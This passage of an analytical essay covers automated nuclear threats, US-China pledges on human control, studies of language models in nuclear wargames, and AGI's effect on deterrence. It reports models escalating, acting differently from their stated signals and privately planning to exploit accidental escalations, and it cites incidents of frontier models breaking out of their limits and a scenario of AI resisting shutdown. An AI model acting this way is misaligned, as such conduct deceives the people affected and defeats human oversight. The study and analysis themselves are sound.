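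Participants in the first study each read one of the two versions, assigned at random, with explicit wording about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second study omitted this wording because a real system might let people override it. In the third, the MPs read both versions in random order, again without this wording.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
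|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (about 39% in both versions) |
| Willingness to cross the red line | Down; strong opposition was 20%, against 10.9% | No significant change | Support down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

The two public samples support the theory that automation makes a threat more credible. The MPs did not think Russia was more likely to carry out the automated threat, but they were less willing to defy it. If automation had no effect on their willingness, a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in 50.

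Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge. An MP might put the risk between 30 and 50 per cent with humans in charge, and between 0 and 80 per cent with a computer in charge. Both ranges have a midpoint of 40 per cent, but the second includes a much worse case. Alternatively, MPs may have thought that a decision to back down would be easier to justify to voters if they could blame an unprecedented machine. The study did not test either explanation.

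The experiment has other limits. It covered one country and one imaginary crisis, and few MPs are experts on nuclear weapons. The trigger was also slightly wider in the automated version. Any NATO missile launch might set off the system, whereas Putin's own threat concerned attacks on Russian forces in Estonia. This difference may explain part of the increase in perceived risk. In the scenario, intelligence agencies also removed any doubt that the system was on, which real agencies might be unable to do.

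Automation also did not make most people give in. In the first study, support for crossing the red line was still between 42 and 47 per cent. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, restricted the advantage to "a limited set of circumstances", which seems about right.

### Why coercion changes the argument

A country under nuclear attack has an obvious motive to fire back, so its threat to do so is already fairly credible, and an automated system like Perimeter mainly helps it carry out the threat. A country that threatens nuclear war over a conquest is able to launch its missiles but has strong reasons not to, so its threat is harder to believe. If automation makes this second kind of threat more credible, an aggressor may gain the most from it.

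The aggressor would also run a serious risk. Suppose its system launches on any alarm and false alarms still happen once in ten years. The chance of an accidental launch during a 30-day crisis is then about 0.8 per cent. In the earlier example, a nuclear war meant a loss of 10,000 and a successful attack a gain of 100, so this risk alone would add an expected loss of 82 and cancel most of the gain. The risk would probably be higher in a real crisis because many more aircraft and missiles would be moving about. If the other side automated its own response, one false alarm could set off both systems.

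Leaders might try to reduce the danger by keeping a secret off switch. But if the target suspects the switch exists, the threat loses much of its extra credibility, so the aggressor would somehow have to convince the target that nobody could stop the launch.

Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automated threats to have a political drawback as well, by making the target more alarmed and more willing to spend on defence. The first study found no significant effect of this kind. They suggest that an ordinary nuclear threat already worried participants so much that automation could add little. That leaves fear of an accident and reluctance to give up personal control as the main restraints on a leader tempted to automate.

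### What Washington and Beijing have promised

When President Biden met President Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024, the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use ...", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, stressed that the United States and China had never said this before. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that China's official summary also affirmed the need for human control, but that it was unclear whether any talks would follow.

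The United States already had a broader policy than the Lima statement, which covers only the decision on nuclear use. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to *informing* that decision, as well as to carrying it out.

China has since returned to vaguer language. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, reports that a November 2025 Chinese white paper on arms control called for human control over "relevant weapon systems", without specifying nuclear ones. China had used the same phrase at the United Nations in 2021. China neither withdrew nor repeated the Lima statement in the white paper, which was an obvious place to repeat it.

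Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". His appeal was general and did not mention weapons.

On the same day, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They agreed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the text contains nothing about AI. They set no date for the dialogue, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

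The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the strongest claim in a television interview the next day. He said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

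Bessent's wording also varied. At one point he said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would seem to rule out a drone that picks its own targets. A rule limited to "major" operations would allow such drones. Either version would cover a nuclear launch, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The clearest written commitment the two countries share is still the sentence that Trump's predecessor agreed to in 2024.

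### What a human decision leaves to the machine

Su and colleagues found that states broadly agree on keeping human control but have not defined which actions it covers. Some may mean that a person must approve each step before it happens (a human "in the loop"). Others may accept a person who supervises a system that acts unless stopped (a human "on the loop"). Even the stricter requirement might permit Perimeter, since an officer in the bunker had to order the launch.

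AI could still shape the launch decision long before anyone makes it. Early-warning software may determine whether a leader hears of an attack at all. Su and colleagues think that fear of missing a stealthy strike could push states to adopt more AI and adopt it faster. They also cite a Chinese specialist, Lu Chuanying, who worries that leaders may doubt a system's output in an emergency because they cannot see how it reached its conclusion. Such doubt could lead them to disregard a correct warning.

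AI may also influence which options leaders consider. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) argues that the Pentagon should use AI to predict how an enemy would react to a strike. Peters, who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, imagines a model that forecasts China's response if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Under the proposal, commanders would treat the forecast as one input among several, and humans would make every decision.

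Peters argues that if AI can predict such reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. But it is hard to find out whether it can. Even if the model were right about Hawaii, a nuclear strike on it would follow only about one in 50 such attacks, and no such attack has ever happened. Peters describes these situations as largely unprecedented, so nobody can check the forecasts against experience. Precise percentages could still sway a commander choosing between two plans. It is also uncertain how language models would advise in a crisis, which researchers have so far studied mainly in simulations.

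Time pressure makes all this worse. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders might come to rely on a machine's recommendations in wartime. Suppose a warning system produces 100 false alarms, and an officer who examines each one independently catches 95 and lets five through. If the officer is rushed and trusts the machine half of the time, about 52 get through, even though a human is still in the loop for every alarm.

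Any time that AI saves in analysis would help only if leaders used it to question the warning.

### Could the promise become a rule?

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements between states that would turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states first identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising. The states could then work out what human oversight means for each nuclear function, and support it with safety standards and reliability tests.

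A rule for early warning might require two kinds of sensor, each with its own software, to agree before officers report an attack. A rule for advice might require leaders to see the underlying evidence and some options that no AI had ranked. For launch, states might ban any machine from sending a valid order and require two people to authorise it. The launch rule would be the easiest to write, but it would not stop a launch if both people believed a false warning.

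Getting the right states to agree would be hard. China and India have stayed out of the main international declarations on responsible military AI, including one that 63 countries endorsed in 2024. They also publish much less than the United States about how they command their nuclear forces. Saalman concludes that this makes it difficult to tell at which stages of a nuclear decision the two countries would keep humans in control. Technical journals, industry reports and the press cover AI's role in each country's weapons more evenly, so Saalman would start talks with that subject.

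Verification is harder still. Satellites can count missile silos, but human control depends on software and procedures inside highly secret buildings. To check American compliance, Chinese inspectors would need to study American launch software, and they would learn how to attack it in the process. The United States could also pass the inspection and install different software the next day. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a program's contents, could reveal such a change, but the inspectors would first have to understand the original program and confirm that the real launch centres were using it. Even then, they would not know whether the officers on duty ever question the software's output.

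States could allow more limited checks, such as publishing the rules on who must approve a launch or inviting observers to an exercise in which officers have to reject a false warning. These checks would give each side a standard for judging leaks and later changes, though they would not prove that a wartime system worked the same way.

A secret backup like Perimeter would be the hardest form of automation to detect. Automation meant to coerce an adversary would be much easier to detect, because the threat works only if the adversary knows about it. A government that used automation this way after promising human control would have to break its promise publicly, and would probably face diplomatic consequences. However, Russia, the country in Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario, has made no such promise.

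## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A leader who keeps control of the launch decision may still ask a language model what to do. Researchers cannot observe this in a real nuclear crisis, so they have models play countries in wargames, simulated conflicts that armed forces have long used to study decisions. The best-known of these studies, published in February 2026, led to headlines about AI being eager to start nuclear wars. The models did escalate readily, but the headlines did not distinguish between several results that differ greatly in seriousness.

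### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two countries were fictional but resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads and a small army, while the other had 347 warheads and a huge army. They clashed in seven scenarios, including a test of alliances, a race for rare minerals and a feared surprise attack.

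In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then publicly signalled what it would do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions came from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and other cities.

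The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, including a threat, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with an action up to three rungs higher. Only the side whose action was replaced knew that it was an accident.

### Threats, strikes and all-out war

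King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same figure for two very different results from the paper, which makes them easy to confuse. In the headline, the figure refers to nuclear signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. Further down, Payne applies it to the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in or near a battle.

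| Highest level reached | Share of all 21 games | Claude's games | Gemini's games | GPT-5.2's games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% (by both sides in 95%) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical strike or higher | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or higher | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 14% | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The second row may slightly overstate nuclear use. Payne counts every rung from a tactical strike upwards as use, including two that are only threats against cities.

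The share of games that include a nuclear strike can also be much higher than the share of actions that are nuclear strikes. An average game had about 31 actions, counting both sides. If each action had a one in ten chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, 96 per cent of games of that length would contain at least one. According to the forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, even the most aggressive model chose a tactical strike or anything higher in at most 11 per cent of its actions.

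All-out war occurred in three games and was deliberate in only one. Gemini chose it by the fourth turn of a scenario whose briefing said that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one and a series of tactical strikes in the other, but accidents turned both into attacks on cities.

During the whole tournament, no model used any of the ladder's eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action they took was to return their forces to their starting positions, which made up 7 per cent of all choices. Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27 per cent of them.

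The evidence of deception is mixed. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of its more serious moves. Payne thinks Claude was building trust in order to exploit it. However, by Payne's most detailed account of the rules, an opponent saw each signal only after both sides had acted, so a false signal could affect a model's reputation but could not disguise the move that went with it. The models' handling of accidents is better evidence. They could have told their opponents that an escalation was unintended, and were prompted to consider doing so, but none did. Some wrote privately about using the confusion to their advantage.

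### The effect of deadlines

Nine of the games were open-ended and could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whichever side held more territory then won. The table leaves out games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

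Claude behaved much the same with or without a deadline, but GPT-5.2 changed. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back, even when it was losing ground, and its opponents came to exploit this. With a deadline, the average level of its actions on Payne's scale rose from 78 to 200, about the same as Claude's. In one 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead after ten turns and treated GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness, but GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won.

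GPT-5.2's written reasoning suggests why. When there was always another turn, restraint kept its options open. On the last turn of a game it was losing, it wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

With so few games, chance could explain part of this. If deadlines made no difference, splits as lopsided as Claude's and GPT-5.2's would each still occur about 6 per cent of the time. The two records also overlap, because Claude won all three of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2 and lost all three with deadlines. The evidence on escalation is stronger. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a tactical strike in only 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline, a difference that would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

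A more serious problem is that Payne set deadlines in only some scenarios, and some of those also had higher stakes. In one, the briefing said that defeat would mean prison or execution for the country's leaders and that "all options must be considered". But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons to win a contest over mining rights, where nobody's survival was at risk, so the deadline probably did matter. Running the same crisis with and without a deadline would show whether it did.

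If the effect is real, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have thought it much safer than it was.

### How much did the rules cause?

The rules gave the models good reasons to escalate. The more aggressive side gained territory, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities could win the game unless both sides launched one in the same turn. Threats against cities gained much more territory once somebody had used a tactical nuclear weapon, which rewarded the first side to use one. A real leader might give up some territory to save millions of lives, but deaths did not affect who won this game, so it is not very surprising that the models never made a concession.

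However, the rules did not force any model to escalate. GPT-5.2 accepted defeat in all four of its open-ended games against other models. When it played against a copy of itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The scoring rewarded aggression, but that can't explain why models playing under the same rules behaved so differently.

The accidents are a bigger flaw. They occurred 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games, and always made the action more aggressive. Real accidents can also make an action less aggressive, as when an order fails to arrive. Payne includes the accidental escalations in each model's totals, as noted in the forum post. At one point he treats GPT-5.2 as willing to start an all-out war, though he stresses elsewhere that it never chose one. Accidents probably influenced later turns too, since the other side took them for deliberate aggression. Testing how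 models cope with accidents makes sense, because real crises have them, but a fair count of the models' choices would exclude them.

### The same question, asked 380,000 times

A study from CSIS and the company Scale AI, first published in August 2026, avoids several of these problems. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 short scenarios and asked eight models to recommend one option for each. About half of the scenarios concern escalation, and the rest concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The scenarios include no opponent, score or accident. The researchers turned them into 9,514 prompts by naming different countries and adding sentences that raised the pressure, and they put each prompt to each model five times.

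In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend restraint, or the threat or use of either conventional or nuclear force.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Prompts with the same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 10% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 20% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 8% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11% | 1.9% | 72% |
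| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 22% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15% | under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Qwen3 | 45% | 15% | 0.9% | 37% |

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. In Payne's games it reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike in every game with a deadline, but in the benchmark it recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than one in 10,000 answers. Part of the gap arises because Payne's result is measured per game rather than per decision. But even if a model chose a nuclear strike in 1 per cent of its decisions, only about 27 per cent of games of average length would contain one. The rest of the gap must come from features the benchmark lacks, such as an opponent who keeps escalating, a score to win and a deadline. Neither study shows which of these matters most.

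Added pressure had much less effect in the benchmark. Telling GPT-5.2 that the country's survival was at stake and that some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate at which it threatened or used nuclear weapons from 13 to 17 per cent. DeepSeek's rate rose from 16 to 24 per cent, and most of the other models barely changed. However, none of the added sentences imposed a deadline.

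The country being advised made more difference. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference may not be bias, since some countries do plan to threaten nuclear use early. The language of the prompt may matter as well. Both studies were entirely in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

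The benchmark's most troubling result is that models often gave different answers to the same prompt. A model's five answers all matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, some answers recommended a nuclear option and others a non-nuclear one. Consistent answers were not necessarily restrained, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

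One weakness of the benchmark is its fixed list of answers. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 19 per cent of the time. The researchers also did not put the scenarios to human experts, so nobody knows whether people would have been more cautious or more consistent.

### Earlier studies and human players

The first studies of this kind used much weaker models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models by simulating eight nations for 14 turns, with the same model playing all eight. All five models escalated, often suddenly and even when the game began without a conflict, and they tended to build up their armed forces. Nuclear attacks made up about 7 per cent of actions for GPT-4-Base, a version without the training that makes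 models safer and better at following instructions. It once explained such an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The figure was about 0.2 per cent or less for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons.

That result suggests that safety training makes a large difference. Payne thinks similar training may explain GPT-5.2's restraint, and that a deadline can partly overcome it. GPT-5.2 insisted on avoiding population centres even when it ordered nuclear strikes, which is consistent with this explanation. But Payne could not test it without access to OpenAI's training data.

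*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models directly with people. It had 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, play through a US–China crisis near Taiwan, then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate such teams in the same game. Players could choose from 21 actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for eight.

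Payne cites this study as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than people, but its results are less clear-cut. The models were more likely to use a new AI weapon, but also more likely to order their forces to hold fire unless fired upon. They were poor at imitating individuals. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and the simulated team members hardly ever disagreed. The more capable models were no better at imitating the experts. When Lamparth and colleagues later expanded the study to 214 experts and added GPT-4o, it matched the experts on nine actions, while GPT-3.5 matched them on 16.

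People might be more cautious than models in a game with nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues note that human players in similar wargames tend to do more to calm a conflict than most of the models in their study. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the US military's early attempts to replace human players with computer models also led to more nuclear use. But Payne's study had no human players, so it cannot show whether people facing the same deadlines would have made concessions.

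Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models shouldn't be treated as wargames, because wargames exist to study human judgment and these games only provide evidence about models. They also suggest that the models escalate because of the texts they learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model that learns from public texts would therefore miss those doubts and pick up the threats. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts.

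Their objection is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict how presidents would behave. It is much weaker when the results are used to predict what advice a president would get from a model, because that depends on the model's own behaviour.

### Models that advise but do not decide

Payne notes that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. But a model that only gives advice can still do harm, and on this evidence its bad advice would more often be to threaten a nuclear strike than to launch one. The models in the benchmark all recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of their answers, though they almost never recommended nuclear use. Threats usually failed in Payne's games, and a real one could lead an opponent to put its own missiles on alert. A leader may still see a threat as a moderate choice, because making it kills nobody.

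The models' inconsistency is also a problem. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one out of every five answers to a question. An official who asks once will probably not see that recommendation. If ten officials ask separately, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of them will, and that official may not know that most of the others received milder advice. Asking many times and showing leaders the whole range of answers would help, and would take little extra effort.

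Rivera and colleagues warn that leaders may come to follow a model's advice with little thought, because a crisis involves more information than they can absorb. The model would then effectively be making the decision. Leaders are most likely to do this under time pressure, and Payne's results suggest that it may also make some models more aggressive. A military that wants to use such a system should therefore test it with realistic deadlines and the same instructions and documents it would have in use. AI companies have already replaced the models in these studies with much more capable ones, so the military would have to repeat the tests for each new version.

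A leader may also never hear of an option that the model leaves out. The Cuban missile crisis ended partly because President Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, a kind of concession that Payne's models never made. Models can suggest compromises in other settings. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed answers to some arms-control questions, the models did so 14 times out of 24, and each time proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. Officials could therefore ask a model directly what their country might offer, though they would still have to judge for themselves whether the other side would accept it.

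## Would armed forces and deterrence survive much more capable AI?

Some military writers expect AI to go far beyond advising leaders and guiding drones and become artificial general intelligence (AGI), or even superintelligence, which would far exceed people at nearly everything. They often treat three questions as one: whether states will still need organised force, whether people will still run it, and whether threats of retaliation will still prevent war. States will probably need armed forces for as long as they have rivals. People's role in those forces is less secure. Deterrence may be in most danger before the technology arrives, if a government believes its rival is about to get it.

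### Would states still need armed forces?

In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) argues that AGI could end war as people know it. The article opens with an imagined future in which an American AGI takes control of the country's defences in May 2030. Within 12 hours, a Chinese AGI judges this a near-certain threat and responds. The two systems destroy each other invisibly, along with nearly all advanced technology, and neither country is sure who won.

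Zweibelson describes a "phantasmal war" in which an AGI would attack a society's ability to tell what is real, rather than defeat its army. It would use forged news, market crashes and cyberattacks that nobody could trace. Soldiers would stay in their barracks because nothing they believed would give them a reason to leave.

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Weisiger doubts that any message, however well made, could persuade people to act against their core interests. People who suspect that a message is enemy propaganda may resist harder. Weisiger also points out that the United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), James Lacey of the Marine Corps War College predicts drastic changes in how wars begin, but agrees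 that an army must still take and hold ground if the losing side refuses to give up.

In a January 2025 article in PLA Daily, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University say they expect AGI to disrupt war more than mechanisation did, mainly by speeding up science. But they conclude that war would still be a way of making an enemy submit, whether or not machines did the fighting. Hu designed the Chinese military's first large computer wargaming system, but the article is not official policy. Chinese military writing since then has mostly dealt with more practical uses of AI.

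The case for continuity is stronger here. Even a phantasmal war is an organised attack by one state on another, and states would have to guard the data centres, power stations and cables it depended on. Armed forces would lose their purpose only if rivalry ended. Zweibelson borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", a single AI that comes to run a society and eventually the world. A singleton with no rivals might need only a police force.

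### Would people still run them?

Lacey predicts that after about 2030 AI will entirely control at least the opening battles of a war, and that any country that keeps humans in the loop, or even on the loop, will lose because it will be too slow. By Lacey's figures, the Maven system made US targeting five times faster, and adding Claude made it another ten times faster. If two AGI-run forces met, the one that paused for an officer's approval would give its enemy time for thousands of unanswered moves.

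In Lacey's scenario, a few million drones attack first to expose the enemy's defences, and a few million more exploit what that attack reveals. The software rewrites itself during the fighting. People still decide whether to go to war, and staff officers write the "commander's intent", instructions perhaps tens of thousands of pages long that guide every decision the machines make until the war ends.

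This assumes that slow decisions hold an army back, but often the army is short of weapons. Lacey puts Ukraine's output at eight million drones a year. If the two opening waves used four million, that would be half a year's production, and faster software would not replace the lost drones. Lacey answers that American industry could build hundreds of millions once it was geared for war, but gearing up takes time. Weisiger expects the rate of resupply to limit even a military that uses AGI well.

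Intelligence has limits too. An AGI might find the best available strategy and still lose by chance. If an attacker can take either of two roads, and the defender can guard only one and chooses it by tossing a coin, even a perfectly intelligent attacker will meet the defenders half the time. Weisiger gives the example of Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which could have ended in disaster if the Allied generals had recognised the plan sooner.

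Enemies would also search for the AGI's blind spots. Lacey accepts that such systems may break down when they meet something outside their training data. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that human supervision guarantees defeat, because an unsupervised system could fail and lose a battle before anyone notices.

Machines will probably take over decisions where a delay of seconds would be fatal, as in missile defence or a fight between drone swarms. People can keep decisions that allow hours or days, such as whether to start a blockade. How far this goes will also depend on how well armed forces assimilate AI. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), reports that Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, considers this the main factor in AI's military impact.

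### What practitioners expect

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked 111 national security practitioners for their views between April and July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87 per cent of them work or have worked for the US government.

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| When AGI-like systems will arrive | Median 2032 |
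| When superintelligence will follow | Median 2038, though 20 people said never |
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| Only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% agree |
| AI should not start military actions that could escalate between states | 70% agree |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% agree |
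| AI's effect on the risk of US–China escalation | 54% expect an increase, 7% a reduction |
| AI's effect on nuclear deterrence or strategic stability | 76% expect one, 12% expect no significant change (42 people answered) |

Most respondents want people to keep the decisions that Lacey expects them to lose, and 62 per cent put AI speeding up decisions beyond human command among their top three military risks. But they support a rule on lethal weapons in general much less than one on nuclear weapons, and a rule that seems sensible in peacetime could be hard to keep if an enemy gained from ignoring it. That may be why 61 per cent want the United States to seek arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons.

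The researchers recruited respondents, all based in the United States, through professional networks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the project. People already worried about AI may therefore have been more likely to take part. The answers show what an influential group believes, and these beliefs could matter in a crisis even if they are wrong.

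### Fast science and slow weapons

Threats of retaliation deter only if the weapons behind them still work. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that the United States can no longer count on this. They wrote the paper for Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. They say defence planning relies on a country building weapons as quickly as science gives its enemies new options. They expect AI to speed up the science so much that weapons-building falls far behind.

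Weapons programmes move very slowly. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. The United States began building its newest class of missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish the first in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. The submarine's designers therefore have to guess what science will make possible sixty years ahead.

AI has already proved some of these guesses badly wrong. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy in predicting the shapes of the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that rate, researchers would not have matched what the AI system AlphaFold achieved within a few years until the 2070s. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations, a gain that faster computers alone would not have brought until 2045.

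AI also makes it affordable to try ideas that are unlikely to work. Generous and colleagues imagine half a dozen mathematicians trying to break a code, and estimate that one promising idea would cost about $1 million. AI agents can generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each idea costs 30 cents, so the AI search would cost less per success than the mathematicians' even if each of its ideas were three million times less likely to work.

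This works only where answers are easy to check. Researchers can test a codebreaking method on a computer, but a new way of finding submarines would eventually need trials at sea.

Pruet and colleagues apply the same reasoning to submarines. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century's progress by 2040, before the last of the twelve planned submarines had gone on its first patrol.

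However, the attacker would also need time to build and install the new sensors. The difference in timing is most dangerous when a discovery needs no new hardware, as with a flaw in the software that carries launch orders. The two papers share an author, Jason Pruet, so they are not independent evidence. The Los Alamos paper recommends a large new AI computing centre for the national laboratories, which would benefit the laboratory that funded the paper.

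### Four ways deterrence could fail

Generous and colleagues think deterrence could survive in some circumstances but describe four ways it might fail. The most familiar is a breakthrough that stops the United States from responding to an attack. They doubt that any change to existing weapons would reliably protect against weaknesses that AI might find, so they suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate. If a rival had an independent 50 per cent chance of defeating each of six systems, it would have only a 1.6 per cent chance of defeating all six. But the rival would see six new weapons aimed at it, and Generous and colleagues admit that this could start a destabilising arms race.

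Deterrence could also fail if nobody can tell who attacked. Satellites detect missile launches, but a disease with a long incubation period could spread for weeks before anyone noticed, and AI could produce false evidence pointing to another country. In the first worked example, doing nothing was worth 10 points to the attacker, and attacking was worth 60, reduced by 80 if the victim retaliated. If the victim has a 95 per cent chance of identifying the attacker and then always retaliates, attacking is worth −16. If that chance falls to 30 per cent, attacking is worth 36, so deterrence fails. Anonymity is less useful for coercion, because an attacker who wants a concession has to ask for it, which could reveal who they are.

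The third danger is that a small crisis may grow before governments understand what is happening. Governments have not said how they would respond to an attack on a data centre, or whether AI companies and their scientists are lawful targets in war. One side may see such an attack as a limited step, while the other sees it as an attack on the core of its economy and armed forces. Generous and colleagues recommend that governments agree in advance on rules for responses and targets.

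Finally, an AI that had escaped human control might not respond to threats. It might have no territory or population to lose, and copies of it could survive an attack. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe several incidents disclosed in July and August 2026 in which frontier models broke out of their intended limits and acted against real systems. These incidents were far less dangerous than what Generous and colleagues have in mind, but they make loss of control less hypothetical.

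Punishment might not deter such an AI, but denial could still work if the AI weighed its chances of success. Good security would make an escape less likely to succeed. But threatening to shut the AI down could backfire. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that people and AI might each want to strike first for fear of the other, even if both preferred to cooperate.

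Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that AI will have no single effect on deterrence. The same feature of AI can both help and harm it. Autonomous weapons may make a threat more believable, but deterrence also requires a believable promise to spare an opponent who complies. A state cannot make that promise if it may be unable to call its weapons off. The PLA Daily article describes a similar dilemma. AGI loses much of its power to deter if people keep the authority to fire, but giving up that authority means machines decide who lives and dies.

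### Why a rival's progress can prompt an attack

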